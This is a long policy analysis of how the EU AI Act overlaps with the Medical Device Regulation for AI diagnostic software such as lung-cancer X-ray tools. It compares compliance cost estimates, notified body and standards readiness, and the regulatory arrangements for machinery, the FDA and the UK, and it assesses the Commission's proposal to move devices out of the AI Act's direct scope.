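Safety is measured by incidents per device, but the number of incident reports also depends on how many devices are in use and what share of incidents is reported. Reports in the EU rose by at least 20% between 2022 and 2024, which could have happened whether devices became much safer or much more dangerous. If reports rose by 20%, the number of devices stayed the same and the share of incidents reported grew from 20% to 30%, then incidents per device fell by a fifth (1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8). If the share reported stayed the same and 10% fewer devices were in use, the same rise in reports would mean that incidents per device rose by a third (1.2 / 0.9 ≈ 1.33).

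The share of incidents that manufacturers report has almost certainly changed, because the MDR tightened their reporting duties and applied them to legacy devices as well as new ones. Corrective actions rose by only about 1% while incident reports rose by more than 20%, which suggests that firms mainly reported more of the incidents that were already happening. But firms may instead have been slow to act on new problems. The increase in reports is also puzzling, because only 26 of 170 companies told the Commission that they were sending more reports than under the old directives. A few large manufacturers may account for most of the growth.

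Reporting can change dramatically without a new law. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a 2012 systematic review, describes British data on the notices that manufacturers send out when they recall or correct a device. The number of notices rose about twelvefold, from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the British regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Most of the rise probably came from better reporting, because the regulator would almost certainly have noticed if devices had become twelve times as dangerous in four years.

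Doctors and nurses also miss or ignore many incidents. In the Commission's consultation, fewer than half of healthcare professionals said they knew where to report a problem with a medical device. According to the scoping review, doctors in various specialties considered reporting futile, impossible or unnecessary, and researchers have criticised the FDA's public incident database for incomplete and inaccurate entries.

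The number of devices in use is also unknown. Eudamed, the new European database, should eventually list every model on the market, but that list won't show how many patients use each one. Four of the database's six parts were due to become compulsory in May 2026. The part for incident reports comes later, and BEUC expects the whole system may not work fully until 2027.

For some implants, registries solve this problem. A hip registry records each operation and whether the patient later needs another, so researchers could compare the same kind of implant before and after the MDR. But *From Registry to Reality*, a 2025 commentary on device registries, notes that outcome data exist for only a small minority of devices, even among high-risk ones. For AI software, the logs that the AI Act requires might provide some of the missing data. If manufacturers design the logs to record every X-ray the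 software analyses, and hospitals share the totals, researchers could calculate faults per thousand patients.

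## Whether the AI Act would repeat the device experience

The AI Act's duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, so the argument that they will drive products off the market currently rests on cost forecasts and an analogy with the MDR. Several of the forecasts are too high for device makers because they include the cost of a quality management system, which device makers already have.

### What the 2021 study estimated

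Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the cost of the Commission's original proposal for the Act, mainly from the time each duty would take. Meeting the requirements on training data, records, information for users, human oversight and accuracy would cost about 17% of what a firm invests in an AI system. Conformity assessment would cost another 13.5%, and each firm could spend up to 330,000 euros setting up a quality management system.

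CEPS, the think tank that led the study, explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applies in full only to companies that don't yet meet any of the requirements. It put the cost of a new quality management system at 193,000–330,000 euros, plus 71,400 a year to maintain it. A company that already has a system doesn't pay all of this.

CEPS was responding to the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, which had forecast that the Act would cost European businesses 31 billion euros over five years. According to CEPS, the forecast applied the 17% to all investment in AI, although the study assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. In 2026, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, published an article with the 31 billion figure in its headline.

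The Center for Data Innovation also estimated that a small business would pay up to 400,000 euros for one high-risk product. CEPS thinks the Center added 330,000 and 71,400. A Commission official told Tech Monitor instead that the figure came from an expert's estimate for the medical devices sector, which assumed a company of 100 employees building a quality system from scratch. The official called this a "truly exceptional case". Either way, most of the 400,000 euros would pay for a quality system, which the maker of certified X-ray software already has.

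Commission staff explained in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the Commission left this cost out of its impact assessment because most companies making AI systems already had a quality system. Ben Mueller, who produced the 31 billion estimate, replied that this only proves the Act favours established firms over new ones. He may be right about AI in general, but a start-up making its first medical device needs a quality system under the MDR anyway.

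Erik Vollebregt, a device lawyer quoted in *Treat AI Act as part of EU ‘regulatory lasagna’ for devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025), disagrees that the MDR system carries over, calling the AI Act's quality system "completely different". That seems too strong, since most of the elements in Article 17 have a counterpart in device law. He is more convincing when he points out that a manufacturer writing one file for both laws has to keep specifying which law's definition of a term it is using.

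An example shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose X-ray software cost 1 million euros to develop. Leaving out the assessment itself, a firm that starts with nothing would pay up to

170,000 + 330,000 + 5 × 71,400 = 857,000 euros

over five years. At 500 euros per licence, it would have to sell 343 extra licences a year. A device maker that has a quality system and already does half of the other work would pay 85,000 euros, or 34 licences a year. The half is invented, and the firm would also have to add data procedures to its quality system, but the same study can clearly support very different forecasts.

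### How 319,000 euros became 600,000

Industry associations now give higher figures. According to DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), an SME could pay up to 319,000 euros initially and 150,000 euros a year after that, and the initial cost rises to 600,000 euros once certification and staff are included. A day later, Bonefeld-Dahl's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026) repeated the 600,000-euro figure for a company with 50 workers.

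Both cite *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which is based on interviews with 23 organisations in sectors from farming to defence, including some in healthcare and medical technology. Kilian heads a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association. The table shows the items that make up the 600,000 euros.

| Item | Joint statement, 12 March | Bonefeld-Dahl, 13 March | Who gave the estimate to Kilian and colleagues |
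|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 319,000, from the Commission's 2021 assessment | 300,000 a year for operations | Legal technology firms (200,000–300,000 a year) |
| Certification | Over 200,000 | Over 200,000 | One medical technology company |
| Compliance staff | About 100,000 a year | 100,000 | AI providers, sector not given |
| Management time | 10–20% | Not listed | AI providers, sector not given |
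| Sum without management time | About 619,000 | About 600,000 | – |

Both lists add up to roughly 600,000 euros, though neither source shows the addition. Both combine estimates from different firms. A legal technology firm's estimate of 300,000 euros a year may well include its compliance staff, in which case Bonefeld-Dahl's list counts staff twice. Kilian and colleagues themselves summarise the cost as 100,000–300,000 euros a year.

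Neither list deducts anything for an existing quality system. The 319,000 is also near the top of CEPS's cost range for building one, so it probably consists largely of that cost.

Only the certification estimate comes from a medical technology company. It is close to the average total cost of a first MDR product certificate (195,000 euros), so the company may have estimated the cost of the whole assessment rather than the part the AI Act adds.

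The joint statement equates the 600,000 euros with 30–40% of an SME's profits, which implies profits of 1.5 to 2 million euros a year. But that is the first-year cost, and each later year would cost 150,000 euros. Over five years, the firm would pay 1.2 million euros, or 12–16% of its profits. If the estimate is right, that is still a heavy cost for a company with 50 workers.

When legislators agreed in May 2026 to move machinery to Section B, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the end of "up to €600,000 in duplicative Year 1 compliance costs" for a typical SME. That figure draws on estimates from firms that Kilian and colleagues interviewed, but the firms had estimated the cost of complying with the AI Act, not the cost of doing the same work twice. Moving a product to Section B also doesn't necessarily remove the work. Team-NB notes that if medical devices had moved too, the AI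 requirements would have gone into the MDR and IVDR.

### What device makers themselves expect

The large surveys of device makers don't provide a better number. The 2025 survey of 245 manufacturers by BVMed and its partners covers only the effects of the MDR and IVDR. In *EU AI Act Set to Boost Medical Device Innovation*, a 2024 survey by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, 45% of respondents named understanding the high-risk classification as their top challenge and only 11% named the cost of compliance. Many may not have worked out the cost yet, since a firm can't budget for compliance until it knows whether its product is high-risk.

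The interviews by Kilian and colleagues are more informative about which firms will struggle. Healthcare companies appeared better placed than firms in previously unregulated sectors because they had experience with the MDR, and one said its existing data procedures made the transition easier. But even they found it hard to fit the two laws together, especially for products that combine image analysis with a language model. One compliance specialist and a fifth of the founder's time are a serious burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees.

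In *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) also relied on interviews and concluded that the AI Act's overlap with other laws, including the MDR, is a bigger obstacle for firms than the Act itself. If so, better guidance on complying with both laws together could help device makers more than dropping a few duties.

### Who is qualified to assess the AI?

The AI Act could start with the same kind of shortage of notified bodies that, according to the European Commission, "created bottlenecks" under the MDR. The EU has 53 notified bodies for devices and diagnostics, but in November 2025 a speaker quoted by RAPS (2025), a society of regulatory professionals, said there were none yet for the AI Act. Probably none of the 53 has been designated under the Act since then, because in May 2026 Team-NB expected that designation could begin only in early 2027, once the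 EU and the member states had adopted the necessary rules.

The timetable is tight. Most notified bodies say that a full MDR assessment takes 13 to 18 months. A manufacturer that wants a certificate for new software by 2 August 2028 would need to sign an agreement between February and July 2027, just as the designation of notified bodies is starting. Designating the first 18 bodies under the MDR took more than two years. Team-NB expects bottlenecks towards the deadline and "a failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices".

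Team-NB represents the bodies that would have to go through designation, so it has reason to want a simpler procedure. The Act also lets existing device bodies assess AI while they wait for the new designation, so certification could continue if member states use this option generously.

The volume of work should also be much smaller than under the MDR. In 2022, notified bodies had to replace about 25,000 old certificates. If 300 new or redesigned AI devices a year need assessment under both laws, and the AI part adds a third to the work on each, the extra work would equal 100 more certificates a year. Notified bodies issued about 7,000 in the year to October 2025.

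A shortage of specialists is more likely. An assessor who knows how bone screws fail can't necessarily judge whether a set of chest X-rays represents the patients of a small clinic. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports Team-NB's warning that a lack of organisations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act. A body with plenty of assessors could still keep the maker of X-ray software waiting if only one or two of them understand image models.

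Even with enough specialists, the procedure might not suit AI. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), all experts at Germany's accreditation body, question whether some of the procedures the Act borrows from product law can assess AI properly. They also argue that borrowing the product laws' risk classes gives too little weight to risks specific to AI. If they are right, firms could pay for an extra check that finds few extra faults, the kind of check most likely to reduce safety.

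### How far the standards have come

In March 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were working on about 35 items for the AI Act's harmonised standards, according to Kilian and colleagues. Firms expected to have six to eight months between the standards' publication and the original August 2026 deadline for sensitive uses of AI, but said they needed at least twelve months to implement a single standard.

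The work was slow partly because the experts disagreed about how to do it. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes disputes over working methods, participation and governance, and some tension between finishing quickly and getting the technical content right. Small firms had little influence, since most of those Kilian and colleagues interviewed took part rarely or not at all.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on its draft goes well. Comments from the consultation are then held over for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Manufacturers get a standard sooner but may have to adapt to a revised one soon afterwards.

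The first major result is EN 18286, a standard for quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists it as adopted on 12 July 2026 and in force since 14 October. This is probably the standard device makers need least, because the MDR already covers most quality management requirements.

Standards are further behind on subjects where the AI Act adds more. The risk management standard was still a draft when it went out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). A planned standard on measuring the accuracy of computer vision would be one of the most useful for X-ray software, but in March 2025 it was at a preliminary stage and had no date for a vote.

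The European Commission says that after a standard is published, it checks whether the standard reflects the Act and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers who follow the standard are legally presumed to comply only once that reference is published.

Late standards affect industries differently. ZVEI's *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the German electrical and digital industry, argues that without standards manufacturers must pay for third-party tests. That matters for products that manufacturers could otherwise assess themselves. A high-risk medical device must be assessed by a notified body in any case, so late standards mainly leave its manufacturer less certain of what will be accepted. The manufacturer has to persuade an assessor that its bias tests are good enough, and another assessor might ask for different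 ones.

### The argument from analogy

The full argument that the AI Act will repeat the MDR experience runs as follows:

1. The MDR led manufacturers to withdraw devices.
2. The AI Act adds costs of the same kind.
3. Manufacturers will therefore withdraw AI devices.
4. Patients will be worse off without them.

Industry usually makes the weaker claim that products could be delayed, rather than lost. MedTech Europe (2025) warned that applying the two laws in parallel without enough alignment "threatens to delay patient access".

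The claim that the MDR led to withdrawals is well supported. In the latest survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, most makers that had dropped devices blamed the cost of re-approval. Some of those devices would have been withdrawn anyway, but hardly all.

The similarity of the costs is only partial, as the table shows.

| | MDR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Devices affected | All kinds | Those with AI, mostly in class IIa and above |
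| Devices already on sale | Nearly all need a new assessment | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| Main new work | Clinical evidence | Training data, logs, fundamental rights |
| Does the cost depend on sales? | Hardly | Hardly |
| Assessors at the start | Far too few | Enough in total, perhaps too few AI specialists |
| Standards and guidance at the start | Incomplete | Incomplete so far |

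Neither cost depends much on sales, so the pressure on small firms and products with few buyers should be the part of the MDR experience most likely to recur under the AI Act. But the MDR's demand for clinical evidence can mean a study lasting years, and the AI Act doesn't require another one. Some of the Act's duties may still be expensive, for example if a firm has to buy and label thousands of X-rays from kinds of patients missing from its training data.

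Higher costs are less likely to lead to withdrawals under the AI Act because, unlike the MDR, it mostly lets firms keep selling existing products without a new assessment. A wave of withdrawals like the one after 2021 is therefore the MDR effect least likely to recur.

The exemption protects software less than it would protect a bone screw, because software changes more often. Suppose that 30% of AI products undergo a significant design change each year. After three years,

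1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

would have lost the exemption. At 10% a year, the share would be 27%. A firm can also cancel a redesign to keep the exemption. The AI Act is therefore more likely to cause stagnation than withdrawals among existing products. Uncertainty may add to this. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* reports MedTech Europe's complaint that the definition of a "substantial modification" is unclear, and a cautious firm may hold back an update that the law would have allowed.

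New products have no exemption, so some may never reach Europe. Healthcare firms told Kilian and colleagues that mismatched rules already made the United States a more attractive first market. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a factory where animals kept triggering the safety light barriers at night, which stopped production. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, then abandoned it after looking at the AI Act's requirements. The story comes from a lobbyist and concerns machinery, but it illustrates a kind of loss that a count of withdrawn products would miss.

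The timing adds to the burden on firms with old certificates. The last MDR deadlines fall at the end of 2027 and 2028, on either side of the date when the AI Act's duties begin. A small company may have only one engineer who understands both the model and the paperwork, and would need that person for both transitions at once.

The MDR experience is weakest as a guide to patient harm, because nobody measured how patients fared after withdrawals. The substitutes also differ, since a doctor may have no good alternative to a withdrawn balloon for newborns' hearts, while a radiologist who loses X-ray software can still read the image. The radiology register lists 28 products for lung cancer, so the hospital can probably buy another one. Losing one product would then do little harm. It could do much more where only one firm makes software for a rare disease, or if hospitals come to rely on AI and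 employ too few radiologists to read every image.

### Waiting for another postponement

The closest parallel with the MDR is that the EU has already set a deadline, found that the standards and assessors weren't ready, and moved the deadline. Slides published by the Council of the EU show that the Commission had proposed letting the duties begin earlier if standards and guidance were ready, with August 2028 as the latest date for products. Under the final law, the duties for products begin in August 2028 whether or not the standards are finished. DLA Piper reports that MedTech Europe wanted August 2029.

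Devices might also leave the Act's direct scope. After legislators kept them under the high-risk duties in May 2026, MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026) announced that the association would turn to the revision of the MDR and IVDR. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that the revision could still take medical devices out of the AI Act. TÜV-Verband represents testing companies, which would lose work if that happened.

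A manufacturer thus has reason to wait. Suppose a firm plans to sell 120 licences a year at 500 euros each, and preparing for the AI Act costs 60,000 euros. It thinks there is a 40% chance that devices will leave the Act. Waiting saves an expected

0.4 × 60,000 = 24,000 euros.

If devices stay in the Act, which has a probability of 0.6, the late start delays the firm's launch by six months and costs it 30,000 euros in sales. The expected loss is 0.6 × 30,000 = 18,000 euros, so the firm should wait. A competitor expecting to sell 1,000 licences would lose 250,000 euros in sales, an expected loss of 150,000 euros, and should prepare now.

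With these invented numbers, large firms prepare and small firms gamble. If the gamble fails, the small firms will all apply to notified bodies shortly before or after August 2028, while the last legacy devices are also waiting for their MDR certificates.

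## Comparing sectors and countries that layer rules differently

Since July 2026, the EU has treated AI in a factory robot differently from AI in X-ray software. The robot's maker will find its AI requirements in machinery law, while the X-ray software's maker will have to meet the AI Act directly, as well as the Medical Device Regulation. The United States and the United Kingdom have no national counterpart to the AI Act and rely mainly on their device regulators. Comparing these arrangements could in principle show whether a second law makes products safer, but only the US system has produced much data on AI devices.

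| Arrangement | Who writes the AI requirements | Who checks before sale | Data on harm from AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | Parliament and Council, in the AI Act | A notified body, for class IIa and above | None on the two laws together before August 2028 |
| EU machinery | The Commission, under machinery law | Usually the manufacturer; a notified body for some machines that learn | None on the new arrangement |
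| EU cars and aircraft | The Commission, under vehicle and aviation law | A public authority | Accident records, which can't isolate the effect of AI rules |
| US medical devices | The FDA, under device law | The FDA | Recalls and incident reports |
| British medical devices | The government and its device regulator, partly through guidance | A private approved body, or the manufacturer alone for class I | Incident reports |

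### How machinery and medical devices parted ways

The AI Omnibus draft that the European Commission presented on 19 November 2025 postponed the high-risk duties but still applied them directly to AI in products. The Parliament wanted to move the medical device regulations (MDR and IVDR) to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so that device makers would find their AI requirements in device law. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted the AI Act and device law to apply side by side.

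A first attempt at a deal failed in April 2026. A deal was urgent because the first high-risk duties would otherwise have started in August without the standards and guidelines that firms needed, as Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* explains. Parliament and Council reached one on 7 May. They considered exempting machinery, medical devices and toys from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties, but exempted only machinery. The Council gave final approval in late June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the EU published the text on 24 July.

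The AI Act originally set two start dates for its high-risk rules, so some accounts give August 2026, others give August 2027, and Taylor Wessing gives both. The sensitive uses in Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to comply from 2 August 2026, and AI in products from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus postponed the rules for sensitive uses by 16 months and gave makers of X-ray software one extra year, until 2 August 2028. The Commission has no power to change the new dates.

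Machinery got an exemption, but medical devices did not. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) credits "sustained pressure from Germany", which has a large machinery industry. Linklaters describes the aim as making the most of Europe's strength in industrial uses of AI. Neither explanation has much to do with safety. If negotiators had looked only at how thoroughly each sector already checks its products, devices would have had the better claim, since most medical AI needs assessment by a notified body and most machinery doesn't.

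There is still a reasonable argument for treating machinery and X-ray software differently. A robot arm that fails to detect a worker may injure anyone who stands there, and machinery law already covers such injuries. X-ray software can also discriminate against some groups of patients, which is harder to address under a health and safety law.

Device makers got two smaller concessions. The Commission may limit AI Act duties that device law already covers, but both laws apply in full until it does. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, excluding AI that only assists users, improves performance or makes servicing more efficient, unless its failure would endanger people. This exclusion could apply to a program that predicts when a scanner needs maintenance, but not to the lung cancer software, because that software is itself a medical device.

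### One set of rules for robots, cars and aircraft

For machinery, the Commission now has to write AI requirements in a delegated act, a detailed rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for Taylor Wessing, explain that these requirements must keep an equivalent level of protection for health and safety. Manufacturers may rely on standards developed for the AI Act until machinery has its own. If neither kind of standard exists, they must still assess the risks using current technical knowledge.

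The maker of a camera system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close will probably have to test whether the camera recognises people in dark clothing or poor light. The AI Act would have required much the same. The maker saves effort by following one law and one set of definitions, but could save little if the delegated act copies most of the AI Act's technical requirements.

Most makers of machinery assess their own products. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires a notified body to assess a short list of machines, including those whose safety functions have "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Lawyers may disagree about whether this requirement covers a model that no longer changes after training. If the requirement doesn't, the maker of the camera system might be able to do the whole assessment itself.

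Cars and aircraft were in Section B from the start, and public authorities play a much larger part in checking them. A national authority must approve each type of car before its maker can sell it throughout the EU. For most aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves the design. The AI Act set the Commission no deadline for writing detailed AI rules for either sector. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, more than a year after the AI Act entered into force.

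Aviation has the best information on failures, because independent investigators examine serious accidents and can often read the aircraft's recorders. Hospitals have nothing comparable for a missed tumour. But aviation's safety record is weak evidence about Section B. It predates the AI Act, most of it involves software that doesn't learn from data, and it reflects close supervision by public authorities, which medical devices would not gain by moving to Section B.

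### The FDA and changes approved in advance

In the United States, the FDA writes the rules for medical devices and reviews the devices themselves. A maker of X-ray software therefore deals with one agency and one definition of risk. American device law excludes some decision-support software but covers programs that analyse medical images.

Having a single regulator doesn't make the requirements strict. Nearly all AI devices have reached the American market through the 510(k) route, which generally doesn't require tests on patients. A manufacturer may therefore face more scrutiny under the MDR alone than under the American system, even though each is a single layer of rules.

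The FDA's most useful idea for AI is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. It has three parts:

1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
2. the method for developing, testing and releasing them;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the agreed method.

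For the lung cancer software, the plan might allow retraining on X-rays from new hospitals. The manufacturer could release the retrained model immediately, but only if it detects at least 91% of cancers overall and at least 80% in patients with scarred lungs. Adding pneumonia detection would require a new application because it changes what the software is for.

The plan depends on a good testing method. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model 20 times, and none of the versions is really good enough. Each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

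1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The manufacturer could then release a poor model while following its plan exactly. A reviewer should therefore ask how many attempts the manufacturer may make and whether it will test the final version on images it has not used before.

The AI Act also allows planned changes, and the European Commission wants the MDR to do the same. Under its December 2025 proposal, a manufacturer and its notified body would agree on a change plan where appropriate. Notified bodies would also have to sort changes into those a manufacturer can make freely, those it must report and those that need approval first. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff paper accompanying the proposal, calls the current handling of changes unpredictable. Change plans could therefore reduce the incentive to leave software unimproved, whether or not devices stay under the AI Act.

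American data can't yet show whether the plans work, because the existing studies of AI device recalls cover products that the FDA had mostly cleared before such plans were common. A useful comparison would follow similar products with and without a plan, and record how often each was updated, how much its accuracy changed and how many faults the updates introduced. Counting recalls alone would be misleading, because a firm that updates its software every month has more chances both to make mistakes and to fix them.

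The FDA also has limited power over hospitals. In 2024 the US health department issued a civil rights rule that required hospitals receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination resulting from the decision tools they use. American hospitals can therefore have legal duties about bias without a general AI law, though these duties are separate from the FDA's review of the product.

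### The United Kingdom's split system

After leaving the EU, Great Britain kept medical device rules from 2002 that implement the old European directives. Private organisations called approved bodies check riskier devices, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supervises the market. Britain also accepts many devices with an EU CE marking. In 2023 the government chose to have existing regulators apply general AI principles, such as fairness and transparency, instead of passing a law like the AI Act.

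X-ray software could face a lighter check in Britain than in the EU, because Britain still puts some diagnostic software in class I. But a firm that sells in both markets may give British hospitals the version that has passed an MDR assessment, because maintaining two versions costs money. British patients would then benefit from the MDR too, and a comparison of the two markets would underestimate its effect.

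Since June 2025, the MHRA has held manufacturers in Great Britain to stricter rules for monitoring their devices after sale and reporting serious incidents. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers to try out ways of testing AI devices before it writes general rules. The programme lets the regulator learn from a few difficult products, but it can't replace independent checks on all the others.

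Northern Ireland still applies EU device law, so the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* explains the Commission's latest plans to the British Parliament. The UK now has two device regimes, which gives researchers an unusual chance to compare which software hospitals in Belfast and Liverpool bought before and after 2021, and how many cancers the hospitals missed.

The study would be difficult because Northern Ireland has only about 1.9 million people and many hospitals on both sides use the same CE-marked products. If 400 lung cancers a year passed through the study's X-ray departments on each side, and the departments missed 10% of them on one side and 12% on the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference after one year would run from about −2 to +6 percentage points. After five years it would still run from roughly 0 to 4, so the researchers might be unsure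 whether there was any difference. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as waiting times and staff shortages.

### The Commission's plan for medical devices

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed removing medical devices from the AI Act's direct duties, less than a month after presenting an Omnibus that kept them there. Article 4 of its proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR deletes points 11 and 12 from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I and adds the device laws to Section B. CPME (2026), a committee that represents European doctors, reproduces the text.

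If Parliament and Council accept this, the Commission would write AI requirements under device law, as it now has to for machinery. Much of the protection could then survive, but only if those requirements are good and ready on time.

An invented example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the AI Act's duties would prevent ten late cancer diagnoses a year from August 2028, but would also lead one supplier to leave, which would cause four more. If devices move to Section B, the supplier stays, but equivalent AI requirements arrive two years late. Patients lose the benefit of the duties for two years, or 20 prevented late diagnoses, and gain four a year because the supplier stays. The move breaks even after

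20 / 4 = 5 years.

Suppose instead that the new requirements are also weaker and prevent only seven late diagnoses a year. By the end of the second year, the move has caused 12 more late diagnoses than it has prevented (20 − 2 × 4). After that, it prevents a net one a year (four from keeping the supplier minus three from the weaker rules), so it takes another 12 years to break even. If no supplier would have left without the move, it never breaks even.

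Taylor Wessing similarly argues that whether firms get a single pathway without duplication depends on the final text and on detailed rules and standards being ready before August 2028.

Article 4 is a small part of a long proposal, most of which relaxes device law itself. These are some of the changes that could affect AI software:

| Subject | Under the MDR now | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|
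| Risk class | Diagnostic software in class IIa or above | Lower classes for some software |
| Certificates | At most five years | No general limit, with periodic reviews |
| Files examined for class IIa and IIb | A sample from each category or group | Fewer; possibly one for a firm's whole portfolio |
| Regular audits | At least once a year | Every two years if there are no safety concerns |
| Clinical evidence | Data from an equivalent device under strict conditions | Looser conditions and more use of non-clinical data |
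| Less serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 30 days |

The first row could matter as much as Article 4. A product that moves from class IIa down to class I would generally lose both the notified body's check and the AI Act's high-risk duties, even if devices stayed in Section A. This is unlikely to happen to software that looks for lung cancer, because missing a tumour is so dangerous, but it could happen to software for milder conditions.

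Examining fewer files would also weaken the AI check, since the same sampling rules apply to it. Suppose a firm has 12 class IIa products, split evenly across four categories, and one of them has a badly trained model. If the notified body picks one file per category at random, it has a 1 in 3 chance of examining that product's file. If it picks only one file from the whole portfolio, the chance is 1 in 12. The Commission would also end the routine examination of further files after certification, leaving fewer opportunities to find the fault later.

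Other parts of the proposal could make patients safer by keeping useful devices available. Orphan devices with old certificates could stay on sale beyond the MDR deadlines if an expert panel confirms their status and they meet certain conditions. New orphan and breakthrough devices would get priority reviews, and small manufacturers would pay lower fees. Hospitals could share in-house devices when this serves patient safety or public health. These changes target products with few buyers, for which fixed costs are hardest to recover.

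### Three billion euros and no impact assessment

The Commission estimates that the measures would save more than 3 billion euros a year. Spread evenly over Europe's 38,000 medical technology companies, this would be about

3,000,000,000 / 38,000 ≈ 79,000 euros each,

though large firms would presumably save much more than small ones. It is also nearly 2% of the 170 billion euros that the European market was worth in 2024.

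Hardly any of the 3 billion seems to come from ending the overlap with the AI Act. The Commission's staff paper lists 19 detailed calculations, on subjects such as audits, safety reports, changes to devices and certificate renewals, and none has AI in its title. The figure is therefore an argument for relaxing the MDR, not a measure of the benefit of moving devices to Section B.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares options before proposing a law. It gives two main reasons: the changes are targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives, and they leave the law's objectives unchanged. It adds that an assessment would not have been appropriate "in terms of timing and efficiency".

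The first reason is weak in the case of AI because there were alternatives. The Commission had just proposed one in its own Omnibus, keeping devices under the AI Act but postponing the duties. The final Omnibus added another by allowing the Commission to remove duplicate requirements one at a time. A change can also leave a law's objectives alone while making them harder to achieve. An impact assessment could have reported how many faults notified bodies find in the files they would stop examining, which would be more useful to patients than the savings estimate.

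Public consultation did not fill this gap. The Commission received 427 valid responses to its call for evidence in autumn 2025, including 260 (61%) from companies and business associations and one from a consumer organisation. Respondents broadly supported simpler rules and better consistency with AI law, but most of them would also save money from these changes. The Commission promises another evaluation five years after the changes take effect.

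### What Parliament and the member states have done

The Parliament's public health committee, which leads on the proposal, has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Parliament already wanted devices in Section B during the Omnibus talks, so the committee has probably kept that idea in some form. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027.

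The member states were less united. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report, records that several governments supported a single framework for AI devices and limits on the AI Act. Some wanted to give the Commission stronger powers to write specific AI requirements under device law, which would help prevent a gap. The member states had also not agreed how much of the EU's cybersecurity law to include.

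This is a change of tone from the Omnibus, where the Council had insisted only a month earlier on keeping both laws. Different officials handled the two files. Health ministers handle the device revision, and they see hospital shortages and complaints about the MDR more directly than they see the case for a uniform AI law.

Several governments also found gaps in the rest of the package and worried about the combined effect of relaxing so many requirements at once. That concern is well founded, because the proposal cuts back file reviews, audits and incident reporting together. Frequent audits can partly make up for a notified body examining fewer files, and incident reports may still reveal a fault it missed. Some governments also feared that lower fees for small manufacturers would endanger notified bodies that are small firms themselves.

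Health ministers agreed the Council's negotiating position, known as a general approach, on 8 December 2026. Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026), a news report, quotes Cyprus's health minister welcoming simpler procedures as a way to keep safe and innovative devices available, but does not mention AI. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the testing industry's association published the same day, criticises the position for lowering AI safety requirements and reducing independent checks. This criticism suggests that the ministers kept at least part of the move away from the AI Act.

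The law has not changed yet. After the Parliament votes, it has to negotiate a common text with the Council. The Omnibus talks took less than two months, from the Council's position in March 2026 to the deal in May, under pressure from an August deadline. The device revision is much longer and more technical. Even if the Parliament and Council agree by mid-2027, the Commission will have only about a year to write AI requirements for devices before the AI Act's duties would have begun.

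### Who wants devices out, and why

MedTech Europe, whose members make the devices, wants a single pathway through the MDR and IVDR. It lobbied for this with DIGITALEUROPE and COCIR, an association that includes makers of medical imaging equipment. They argue that device law is already rigorous and adding the AI Act "does not raise the bar" but creates extra paperwork and delays new products. MedTech Europe's August 2025 paper, *The medical technology industry's views on simplification of EU digital legislation*, had still put a later start date at the top of its list.

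MedTech Europe's claim that the AI Act doesn't raise standards is too strong, because the logging duty does raise them. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the association's request for "timely inclusion" of the high-risk AI requirements in device law (MedTech Europe, 2026), since there would be no reason to include them if they added nothing. The association's better argument is that one law with one set of definitions would be easier to follow. The saving would be smaller than the phrase "double regulation" implies, since the AI Act already provides for one assessment by one notified body.

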